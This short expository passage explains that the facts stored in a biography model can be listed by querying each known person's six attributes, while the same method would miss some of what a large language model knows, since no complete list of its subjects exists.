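Researchers can list the facts a biography model has stored without decoding its weights. They know all the names and relations, so they can ask for each person's six answers and record the results. The same method would leave out some of what a large language model has stored, because nobody has a complete list of the subjects it has learned about.
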